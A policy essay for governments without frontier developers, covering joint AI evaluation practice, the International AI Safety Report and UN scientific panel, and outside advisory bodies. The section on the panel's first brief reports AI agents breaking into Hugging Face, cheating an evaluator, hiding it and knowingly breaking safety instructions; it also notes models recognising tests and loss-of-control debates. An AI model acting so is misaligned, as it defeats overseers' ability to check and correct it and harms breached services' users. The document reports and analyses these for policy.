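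However, some of these lessons soon become outdated. Neither model improved much after about a million tokens per attempt. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on a British cyber test, so an institute that had kept to the 2025 limit would have badly underestimated it.

The testers also found faults in the puzzles. The instructions for one named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Using a keyword search, the testers found signs of similar technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, but a low score on a faulty test is not good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

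### The 2026 guidance, step by step

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science included many of these lessons in *Best Practice*, which its members completed in July 2026. The document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and use software or a judge model to score the results.

An institute should start by writing down why it is running the test and exactly what it wants to measure. For example, "answers factual questions about this year's personal income tax" is specific enough to test, and readers can see from it what the result will not cover, whereas "understands tax" is too vague.

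Next, the institute looks for a suitable public test and reads some of the questions. If nearly every model scores close to 100%, the institute cannot use the test to tell them apart. If the questions have been online for years, models may have trained on them. Scores from human tax advisers would help the institute decide whether 70% is a good score.

The institute then decides whether software can do the scoring. Members warn that automated scoring can push evaluators towards whatever is easy for software to score. An institute that uses an AI model as the scorer should check a representative sample of the model's scores against human ones.

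Institutes that test models jointly must decide how far to treat different models alike. They should always score the models the same way. But to find out the best each model can do, they may need to vary the instructions, because wording that suits one model can make another perform worse.

Adjusting the instructions carries a risk of its own, since an evaluator who keeps changing them until the score goes up may only be fitting them to those particular questions. Members therefore recommend splitting the questions into three groups that do not overlap:

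- two to five questions for first experiments
- roughly 70–80% for adjusting the instructions and settings
- roughly 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at until then

A small institute should not follow these percentages too closely. If it has 200 tax questions, it may be left with only 50 for the final score. A model that gets 40 of them right scores 80%, but the likely range is about 67% to 89%. The members call the split a rule of thumb and say the number of questions in each group matters more. With so few questions, it would probably be better to adjust less and keep more of them for the final score.

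Before the full test, the institute does a small trial run to catch mistakes. It records the exact model version, the settings, whether the safeguards were on, and which company hosts the model, since two firms can offer the same model with different capabilities. The institute should also keep complete logs, because an average score cannot show why a model failed.

Finally, people read the transcripts, especially those with failed or strange answers. They check whether the model found answers online or seemed to know it was being tested. They also compare the results with published scores and report how uncertain the final figure is.

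This is sound advice, and most of it would have prevented mistakes that the institutes had made themselves. But it does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, the two things a small institute needs most if it wants to test models in its own languages and advise ministers. The members also left open what evaluators with little money should do first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's proposed answer, which is to decide which results would change the next step, then start with a quick test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

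The guidance has no legal force, but it may still have some influence in Europe. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, evaluations should be valid and reproducible, and the guidance offers one way to meet that standard.

### What evaluators should report

The Canadian institute took up another open question, how much evaluators should disclose. Its advice, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, covers all tests, whether scored by people or machines. Each item on the list protects an official from a particular mistake.

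| What to report | Why an official needs it |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | A test for comparing models may reveal little about whether one is safe in a benefits office |
| Type of user the test represents | A model that refuses a single request may give in after hundreds of rewordings, so a result for ordinary users does not cover criminals |
| Method of scoring, and how much of it people checked | A judge model may miss many of the bad answers |
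| Source, date and language of the questions | A correct answer can change with time or place, such as the name of the prime minister |
| Exact model, version and settings | The product on offer may differ from the one that the evaluator tested |
| Likely range of the score | Two bidders' scores may differ only by chance |
| Scores of other models on the same test | If all of them do very well, the test is no help in choosing |
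| Ties to the developer | The official can decide whether to ask for a second, independent test |

The institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible, but it accepts that some details should stay private. These include test questions about building weapons, working methods for breaking safeguards, and a large part of any test set that developers could use for training. Evaluators can still describe how they created and checked the private questions, and perhaps publish invented examples. An official would then have some reason to trust the result without seeing anything dangerous.

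The institute supports standard report templates but warns that very rigid ones could encourage gaming. Some rigidity helps officials, because two reports are much easier to compare if both give the same information in the same place. A short compulsory list like the one above, with room for extra detail, would probably satisfy both the institute and officials.

### What a small institute gains from taking part

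The main benefit of joint testing is contact with people who have made the same mistakes. Singapore corrected its maths score because American and British testers reviewed the code and transcripts with its team. Testers working alone might have published the wrong score without ever finding out.

A country can take part in joint testing before it has much capacity of its own. Australia did so before it had announced its institute, and drew on five outside groups, including a unit of the national science agency and a university institute, according to the Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

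Members can also influence how the others test. In the multilingual exercise, annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. After some objected, Singapore kept the verdicts on a separate sheet in the agent exercise. Kenya's fraud tasks added risks that matter in East Africa to an international test.

The methods and software are free to everyone, so they are less of a reason to join. Peru, which is not a member, can read the guidance and download Inspect and Singapore's testing software, Moonshot. But it would not have access to the meetings or to colleagues it could call when something does not work.

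Membership does not give an institute early access to new models, and almost all of the models in the exercises were available for anyone to download. Membership also does not give an institute a right to other members' unpublished results or any power over a developer.

Taking part in joint testing may not teach an institute to run tests. Adan and colleagues coded every member's role in all three joint exercises and found that the institutes in charge always ran the models themselves. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office also ran some tests. The researchers found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Kenya's role grew from marking the models' Kiswahili answers to designing tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap" because Kenya contributed expertise without gaining the means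 to repeat the test or to decide for itself what counts as harm.

The documents cannot show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. Canada is rich, so national wealth does not fully explain the pattern. Having one institute run everything can also make sense if the aim is to compare languages fairly. But Kiswahili was among the languages in which the judges were least reliable, and the Kenyan staff who could best spot the judges' mistakes had little control over how the scoring worked.

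Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each lead at least one part of an exercise. This would be much easier to arrange than early access. Kenya can run a model that anyone can download without the developer's permission, but it needs computing power, and the researchers found no public record that its institute has any of its own. The members plan to work on agents next. If they run another joint exercise, they could pay for that computing and let Kenya run and score the Kiswahili part itself.

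## International scientific reports and panels

Most governments do not belong to the Network, and many have no AI safety institute. They can still read a scientific assessment, a report in which appointed experts review the state of knowledge for governments. Two projects produce such assessments of advanced AI: the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit, and a UN panel that started work in 2026. Anyone can download their reports, and governments have no veto over what the experts conclude. But both projects rely mostly on published evidence, so their reports are more useful for understanding a type of risk than for judging whether a particular model is safe.

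### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared account of what scientists knew about advanced AI, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work. His team published an interim report in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

More than 30 people write the report under Bengio, most of them from universities and research organisations. Governments nominate an advisory panel rather than the writers. The panel's members come from over 30 countries and international organisations and, according to Bengio and colleagues, provide "technical feedback only". Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The advisers then read a full draft, along with a group of senior researchers and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider all the comments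 and use those they find appropriate. A Kenyan adviser could therefore point out an error about mobile-phone fraud and suggest a better study, but could not make the writers delete a finding that embarrassed the Kenyan government.

The nominating governments listed in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States. No government approves the text, so the absence of the United States probably reduced the report's political weight more than it affected the content. Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, a Montreal institute where Bengio also works, run the secretariat. The companies that reviewed the report include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A sceptical government could object to any of this, although the chair and writers have the final say over the text.

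The report describes disagreements in its text, without votes or minority statements. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be severe. Officials can learn from this that the question is open, but not how many experts hold each view. A disclaimer in the 2026 edition says the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it.

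More than a year passed between the two full editions. To shorten the wait, the team published two Key Updates in October and November 2025, one on new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the other on safeguards and risk management. Readers of the January 2025 edition waited less than nine months for new findings, and the updates were short enough for an adviser to read in an afternoon.

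### What the 2026 edition says about 2030

Bengio and colleagues consider three paths for AI capabilities to 2030 plausible. Progress could slow or stop, perhaps because developers run short of data or energy. It could continue at its current rate, or it could speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. Bengio says the team used new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make its scenarios more specific than in the first edition.

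The executive summary does not give the likelihood of each path. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines its likelihood terms numerically, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. There is good reason to be more cautious about AI, because there is no long record of forecasts to check against. But an official deciding whether to sign a ten-year contract for an AI system needs probabilities for the three paths to calculate an expected cost.

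The official can still check whether the contract would be acceptable on each path. If progress stops, the ministry may have paid for improvements that never come. If progress speeds up, the system may be obsolete in two years, and an early-exit clause would be worth paying for. The report also names the conditions behind the fast and slow paths, so the ministry knows to watch energy supply and the use of AI in AI research.

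### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. According to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*, the panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity for three years, declare conflicts of interest, and elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

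More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's forty seats. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital technology office and UNESCO had reviewed them independently, the Inquirer reported. The General Assembly confirmed the forty members in February 2026. The Trump administration complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The digital technology office, which helped choose the members, also coordinates the panel's secretariat.

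The membership of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is far more international than the AI industry. The panel's preliminary report (2026) lists two Americans, two Chinese and 36 people from other countries. Eight are from African countries, including Senegal and Uganda, and four are from Latin America and the Caribbean. The list gives nationalities but not employers, and an expert from a poor country may have spent a career at an American university.

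The General Assembly asked the panel for a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and for shorter "thematic briefs" on urgent issues. These should be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. The mandate excludes military AI, and the panel takes this exclusion to also cover chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. A defence ministry will therefore get little from the panel on autonomous weapons.

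Each yearly report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that the same resolution created. The panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write a report for the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person, and called the report preliminary.

The panel launched the report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue, so delegates had little time to read it. The panel's *Preliminary Report* web page offered the executive summary in all six UN languages but the full text only in English and French. This was still better than what many delegations had before. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never taken part in a debate on AI, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The next yearly report is due for the second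 Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The Dialogue also lets governments influence which questions the panel studies, although they cannot edit its findings. The panel has said it will take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and is ready to take on new tasks that member states set.

### The first thematic brief

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, the panel published its first brief, about the break-in at Hugging Face that summer. According to the panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, OpenAI's agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and no human directed the individual steps.

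The panel's main message to governments is that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. The simplest explanation of the incident is that OpenAI neglected basic cyber security, but the panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. If so, better firewalls would help only until agents learned to get around them.

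The panel also argues that governments should pay more attention to agents and the systems around them, not just to models. Failures can cross company and national borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern. This matters in practice for a government without a frontier developer, because even a perfect investigation of the Medicare breach in Canberra would have shown only one of the many incidents that OpenAI eventually found.

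The panel describes how aviation, nuclear power and cyber security deal with dangerous systems, through methods such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. It presents these methods as options and makes no recommendations. A minister deciding whether to require incident reports within two days or fifteen would need advice from another source.

The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is more dramatic, warning that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". But the panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and officials who quote the warning should also quote that caveat.

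### How the two compare, and what the IPCC does differently

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers but not writers | Three UN bodies reviewed candidates; the General Assembly appointed members |
| Government approval of the text | None | None |
| Speed | Full editions about a year apart, with two updates between them | Yearly reports, with briefs on urgent subjects |
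| Scope | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and social effects of AI, except military uses |
| Poorer countries | Some nominate advisers, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda | Members from all five UN regions |
| Non-public evidence | No right to it | No right to it |

Unlike the IPCC, neither body lets governments bargain over its findings. IPCC authors write the long chapters themselves, but government delegates must approve every sentence of the summary for policymakers, usually in a meeting with the authors that lasts about a week. The authors can reject changes that contradict the science. Governments find it hard to dismiss a sentence they have already accepted, which is probably why climate negotiators rely on these summaries so much.

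Line-by-line approval would work badly for AI at the moment. The last full round of IPCC reports took from 2015 to 2023, and a cyber security finding would be useless within a fraction of that time. Politics would be an even bigger problem. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). If every country had to agree on each line, his government could have held up any finding about American companies. The AI assessments give up some political commitment to be faster and blunter, which looks like the better choice while the technology changes every few months.

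The UN panel has better formal protection from governments than the International AI Safety Report once the panel's members are in place. The members promise not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for much of the panel's first year. Britain has a more visible role in the International AI Safety Report because it chose the chair, helps to run the secretariat and owns the copyright. But the General Assembly appoints the UN panel's members, so governments could try to influence the next selection in 2029.

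The UN panel has the clearer advantage in covering poorer countries. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 International AI Safety Report to new risks from the most capable systems. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because the UN panel would cover wider issues. The UN panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Ethiopia's health ministry can act on that finding without knowing anything about frontier AI. Berliner Zeitung reports on a later panel paper about the value of testing in local languages.

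### Objections and replies

Assessments of AI go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. If that trend applies here, by December agents could reliably do some tasks that take a person between 80 minutes and almost three hours. An official who first read the report then and relied on its half-hour figure would be planning for much weaker agents than those on sale.

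Updates help. The UN panel published its brief only 26 days after OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, but as an "advance unedited version", so readers got it sooner with less checking. Many findings also stay useful for longer than the numbers do. In 2028, officials will probably still need to know that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and that developers know more about their models than anyone else. A ministry could use the yearly report for these findings and ask an institute for current scores.

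Another worry is that experts who have to agree will water down their warnings. Consensus seems to have reduced the precision of the UN panel's warning more than its severity. The panel's members come from 37 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Their preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", though no member has to endorse every point. The panel warned that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but did not say how likely those outcomes are, which made the warning easier to agree on.

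The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel share some of their experts, so an official who cites both as independent confirmation of the same point is partly counting the same people twice. Bengio, who also campaigns on AI risk, leads the report and co-chairs the panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advise the report and sit on the panel. Dozens of other people shape each text, so neither is only Bengio's opinion.

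The dependence on developers is harder to address. The UN panel warns that government experts mostly receive the data developers choose to share, and it has the same problem. Its first brief relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the independent testing organisation METR, and wider research. This evidence was unusually good because the victim of the incident was a technology company with its own records and a reason to publish them. Most problems inside a developer have no such victim, so the panel may never hear about them.

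El Balad reports that Guterres has invited experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to take part in the panel's work. These experts could explain what the published evidence leaves out. But developers' staff have confidentiality agreements and often own shares in their employer, and institute staff may know things they cannot share. The panel would gain more from an agreement that lets a few members read sensitive material and publish conclusions without the details. Institutes already do something similar when they publish a score and withhold the attack method.

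Finally, a report for the whole world cannot answer national questions. The UN panel cites evidence that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, relative to others, in the occupations most exposed to AI. It also cites Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Kenya's finance ministry cannot simply apply either result to Kenya, where far more people work informally.

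A global assessment can offer governments a list of things to check at home. The panel describes an AI system that helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The system worked alongside an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment. Before expecting the software to save as many people's sight in Kenya, officials there should find out whether patients who test positive could see an eye doctor. The panel also warns that safeguards may miss a scam that uses mobile money and a local language, and Kenyan testers could check for this.

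Most governments have nobody who can do this local work. The panel says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mainly poorer ones, are not involved in major discussions of AI governance. These countries may have no independent advice other than the reports, and may also find them the hardest to use.

### Who has used them

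There are many citations of these reports but very little evidence that they influenced decisions. A citation shows only that someone had the report. Showing influence would require some sign that the decision would otherwise have been different, for example a draft that changed after officials read the report or an official's account of what persuaded them.

The New Delhi summit offered an ideal audience for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Britain's AI minister expected the organisers to showcase it there. The 86 countries that signed the summit's statement agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They made no concrete commitment to regulate AI, and nothing in the statement required such a large scientific report to support it.

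allAfrica's *New Initiative Targets AI and Reliable Climate Change Information* reports that the UN, UNESCO and Brazil quoted the UN panel in climate guidance from an initiative they co-chair, in November 2026. They used the panel's remark that "producing fluent text is easier than producing factual text" to support a request that AI companies assess how their systems affect climate information. They could have made the request without the panel, since that weakness of chatbots was common knowledge.

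Timing can also make a report look more influential than it was. In the same week as the panel's first brief, leaders from some twenty countries called for tighter control of frontier models. Two months later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework with independent tests and cross-border incident reports, both of which the panel had just described. But in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Gill, the UN technology envoy who helped organise the summit, says concern over the incidents themselves led to it. He adds that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from about 50 in 2025. Agents breaking into public websites would have worried governments even if no panel had written about it. The brief may still have had the modest but useful effect of giving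 them a common vocabulary.

Singapore is a better example of influence on a government without a frontier developer. In 2025 it brought researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and the resulting Singapore Consensus states that it builds on the International AI Safety Report. However, the Consensus is a research agenda and did not require any agency to change a rule or a contract.

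The clearest link to legislation is in California. Before the state passed Senate Bill 53, a working group convened by the governor published a report on frontier AI policy. The group drew on the International AI Safety Report to describe the risks, and the legislature then cited the group's work in the law. The group clearly influenced the legislature, but it is less clear that the international report influenced the group, which could have found the same research by itself. Two of the working group's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also belong to the international report's writing group. California's legislators may have benefited more from access to people who knew the international report than from the report itself.

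## Independent organisations, appointed advisers and secondees

California's legislators could consult people who had helped to write the international report. Other governments find such people in outside organisations, on official advisory bodies, or on temporary postings inside departments. Outside organisations can publish freely but may struggle to get meetings with ministers, while secondees attend those meetings but usually have to keep the discussions confidential.

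### Organisations outside government

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, spends about 80% of its effort on AI safety and the rest on risks such as pandemics. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, worked in the Australian public service for 15 years, including on cyber security and counter-terrorism. The charity adapts foreign research to Australian conditions and waits for a moment when the government might act on it. It then promotes its proposals publicly through Senate testimony, the press and allies such as unions and church groups, while briefing ministers and their advisers in private. It reported that its meetings with elected officials increased about tenfold from one year to the next.

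Good Ancestors' most traceable result is the Australian AI Safety Institute. In January 2025, the organisation's *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) asked the Treasury to fund an institute at $8–50 million a year. The government announced one ten months later, with a budget that averages about A$7.5 million a year, slightly below the requested range.

Good Ancestors was not alone in pushing for an institute. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), which quotes Sadler as the group's spokesperson, says Australia's AI safety community had been calling for one since 2023. The national academy of technology and engineering (ATSE) had also recommended an institute in a report published only a week before the announcement, according to its *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity*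 (2025). Australia had also signed a declaration at the 2024 Seoul summit that, in Good Ancestors' reading, committed it to creating one. The charity probably made the decision easier by giving officials a costed proposal, but the government might have reached it anyway.

Outsiders cannot check most of Good Ancestors' other claims. It says the government has used its briefs in internal decisions and changed a fund's rules so that grants could cover global catastrophic risks. It also says it cannot share all its evidence publicly, which is normal for private advice but means donors have to take some of the results on trust.

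The Treasury submission began with economic arguments. Australians would adopt AI faster if they trusted it, it argued, and the world market for testing and assuring AI systems would reach $276 billion by 2030. Catastrophic risk was the fourth of its five reasons. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recommends looking for policies that reduce AI risks and also serve a government's other goals, provided that the benefit is real and not used as a pretext. The submission seems to pass this test because it stated its safety concerns openly, though a Treasury official should be wary of a market forecast from a group seeking government spending.

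The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), in Paris, puts more of its effort into teaching. It started with short training camps called ML4Good and runs accredited courses at the École normale supérieure. Segerie (2026), in *CV Segerie 2026*, reports that the centre has seven staff and that organisers have repeated the camps more than 20 times, with funding from the European Commission. Some of the people it trains may later work for governments, which would be a slow but lasting way to reach officials.

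CeSIA also campaigns. Its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on things AI must never do. Twelve Nobel laureates endorsed it, and its supporters presented it at the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. This result is traceable, but it shows only that the campaign was heard. At home, CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* criticised the Commission's plan to simplify the AI Act, arguing that it would make companies judges in their own case.

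AI Governance and Safety Canada took a more conventional route, publishing a plan for the federal government and sending parliament proposals to strengthen Bill C-27, which contained the country's first general AI law. The bill died when the prime minister suspended parliament in January 2025, and the work on its details was lost. Outside organisations cannot control such timing, so Whittlestone also advises them to keep proposals ready for the next time governments take an interest.

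Africa has fewer organisations of this kind. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers through fellowships and publishes work on AI governance. Its natural audience includes the Kenyan officials drafting a law that would create an AI commissioner. These officials have no domestic evaluation body to consult.

### Appointed advisers

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission chooses the members for their expertise and their independence from AI companies. Its 2025 call sought up to 60 people for renewable two-year terms. Each member must publish a declaration of interests, protect confidential information and refuse instructions from anyone.

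Unlike most advisory bodies, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert sets out the facts and the panel's reasoning. The Act then allows, but does not oblige, the Commission to demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model itself. When the panel needs information from a developer for its work, it can also ask the Commission to request it. Members therefore have a route to non-public evidence, which the UN's scientific panel lacks, but the Commission controls that route.

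National regulators in the EU may call on the same experts, sometimes for a fee. This could help a country like Malta, which may need a specialist in biological risks for two weeks but not as a permanent employee.

Britain's Council for Science and Technology advises the prime minister, who appoints its members. The government's code of practice for scientific advisory bodies requires members to declare their interests in a register. Under separate principles, ministers should publicly explain decisions that go against scientific advice, and should normally meet the advisory body's chair before rejecting its advice. Dutch law is stricter and gives the minister three months to tell parliament what the government thinks of a statutory advisory council's report. This rule applies to the Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs, which reported on autonomous weapons in 2021.

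A government with a duty to reply to advice can still reject it, but somebody in the ministry must read the report and write down the reasons for rejecting it, which parliament can then question. Australian officials judged what the Medicare breach meant for regulation before their own AI safety institute had heard of the breach. If they had been formally required to ask the institute and answer its advice, they would at least have known that another opinion existed.

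The same people often advise governments officially and campaign outside them. Segerie is an OECD expert on AI and an official evaluator for the part of the EU's code of practice that covers harmful manipulation. Gradient Institute, an independent research organisation in Sydney, reports that it sat on 12 advisory boards and working groups in 2025 and shaped 80% of the Australian government's AI guides for industry. It does not define "shaped", which could mean anything from writing a guide to commenting on a draft. Gradient also works with Australia's AI safety institute on the risks of several agents acting together, according to the ADM+S Centre. A small country has few specialists, so excluding everyone with another role would leave its councils nearly empty. Publishing members' interests is a more realistic safeguard.

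### Secondees and fellows

The European Commission borrows officials from national governments as "seconded national experts". Their home employer keeps paying their salary, and the Commission adds an allowance. A first posting can last up to two years. While there, the experts must serve only the Commission's interests and protect its confidential information. Most will probably return to a national administration, because they still have a job at home.

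A Portuguese official who spent two years in the AI Office reading developers' safety reports could not repeat their contents back in Lisbon, but she would know what a good report looks like, which questions developers tend to avoid and whom to call in Brussels. Her ministry would lose most of this knowledge if it then moved her to agriculture, or if a developer hired her at three times the salary. To help assess whether a scheme works, its organisers should therefore record where members are five years later and whether they still work on AI. These records would not show whether anyone used the members' expertise, since an expert can stay in a department for years without being asked for her opinion.

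Other fellowships train people outside government. Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship* describes a programme the organisation ran in 2024–25 with Arcadia Impact, which organises research groups on AI governance. One group of fellows argued that Pacific island states could form a voting bloc at the UN and use their experience of climate diplomacy to influence AI rules. Schwab and colleagues produced their survey of twenty jurisdictions over a single summer in a later Arcadia Impact programme. Such programmes can give officials useful research cheaply, but the fellows do not learn how a department makes decisions.

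Recruitment is another problem. Before Australia's institute opened, Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that they were excited about the institute but warned that too much bureaucracy could put off the best candidates. One of the charity's donors, writing on the funding site Manifund, was impressed that Sadler thought he could achieve more outside the civil service than in it.

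Moving experts into government also leaves everyone else less informed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy writer Anton Leicht said that people who used to argue about AI policy in public essays were taking jobs inside governments and companies. The information they need is moving there too. He still sees value in outside work, partly because foreign governments may distrust an explanation that comes from a developer or an intelligence agency. The shift away from public essays matters a great deal for countries without a frontier developer, because they will not be in the meetings in Washington.

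### Leicht's argument

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks many independent advisers are giving these governments the wrong advice. In January 2026 Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argued from three premises:

1. Pressure from outside does not change how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models.
2. Advisers who push for it lose credibility, both in Washington and at home.
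3. Their time, money and influence would do more good if they helped their own countries cope with AI.

Leicht supports the first premise with the history of technology regulation. The EU's data protection law changed companies' behaviour worldwide because specialists negotiated it while few politicians were paying attention. AI is now a central political issue, and the American government watches for foreign rules that affect its companies. Leicht thinks the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is well designed, but he expects that a developer that found it too burdensome would ask the American government for help, and that Europe would give way.

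Advisers have a credibility problem both in the United States, where opponents can dismiss safety proposals as European imports, and in their own countries, where the advisers seem to want to use scarce diplomatic influence for a global cause. Leicht gives the example that some safety advocates are reluctant to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race.

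He wants advisers to work instead on defences against misuse, the economic effects of AI and national strategy. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare. If AI moves income from local workers to American companies, the US government can tax those companies, but most other governments cannot. He believes advisers have to choose between this work and campaigning for foreign constraints, because the field has few skilled people and such campaigning makes officials less willing to listen to them on anything else.

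### Does outside pressure fail?

Much of what has happened since January supports Leicht's argument, including the American rejection of global governance in New Delhi, the June export controls and the reported request to make British testers wait. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* describes Gold Eagle, a White House programme for finding and fixing security flaws. The programme would let the administration, rather than the companies, decide who gets early access to the most powerful models.

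On disclosure, however, the AI Act has already led to a reported notification of the Hugging Face break-in, which California's narrower rules might not have required, and to formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. These results weigh against Leicht's doubt that the Act's transparency rules added enough to California's to justify the effort. Australia's parliamentary inquiry also got OpenAI to promise faster notification without any law on the subject.

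None of this tests his harder prediction, because answering a request for documents is a small burden for a developer. Nobody will know whether Europe gives way under pressure until the AI Office tries to impose a large fine or delay an important launch.

Researchers also disagree about whether European rules can affect models sold elsewhere, and Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write better documentation only for European customers, which is cheap because the expensive part is already done. The other is that the EU's code requires safety measures in the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much, so the European version becomes the global one. The second argument is stronger for safeguards trained into the model than for risk reports, so an official in Nairobi might benefit from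 European safeguards without seeing the European documentation.

Another reply is that the host states might decide to limit development for their own reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that a pause on superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything of economic value) must go against a country's interest. It also cites a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing such systems until they are demonstrably safe and controllable. If opinion in Washington changed, proposals that foreign experts had already worked out could become useful.

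Leicht is sceptical of a pause even then. He told 80,000 Hours that a slowdown at the frontier would hurt the United States in the area where it leads, while China could keep improving its chips and spreading AI through its economy. Yet he was sympathetic to banning the most extreme forms of AI research by AI, in which systems improve themselves too fast for anyone to supervise. He mainly objects to the idea that other countries can force limits on Washington, and the year's events support him on that narrower point.

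### Does it damage advisers?

There is much less evidence for the second premise. CeSIA campaigned for international red lines, the kind of work Leicht criticises. Its director says that it still has Commission funding for its training camps and that he still has official advisory roles. In May 2026, it and a well-connected French forum jointly consulted research funders (*Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA's Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research (2026)*). So CeSIA does not seem to have lost much access in Europe because of the campaign.

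Good Ancestors also kept its access to ministers, but its main request was for a national institute, which Leicht would presumably welcome. Its success is therefore little evidence of what happens to advisers who ask for more. Neither case is evidence about Washington, where Leicht thinks the damage is greatest. Failures are also hard to observe, because officials who stop taking an adviser's calls rarely say why.

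The summer's incidents probably made warnings about frontier development easier to defend. A minister could hardly dismiss the subject as a concern only for other countries after an experimental agent had broken into the minister's own health statistics portal. But this could change again, and Leicht's warning remains sensible for advisers who ask a government to spend money or offend an ally for the world's benefit. They should be able to say what the country itself would gain.

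### Should effort move to resilience?

The third premise is strongly supported where it recommends more work on national defences. Hospitals need to repair software faster whether or not anyone slows frontier development. Leicht also foresaw the access problem in an essay published in *Threading the Needle* on 13 May 2026, a month before the American export controls. Its subtitle predicted that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

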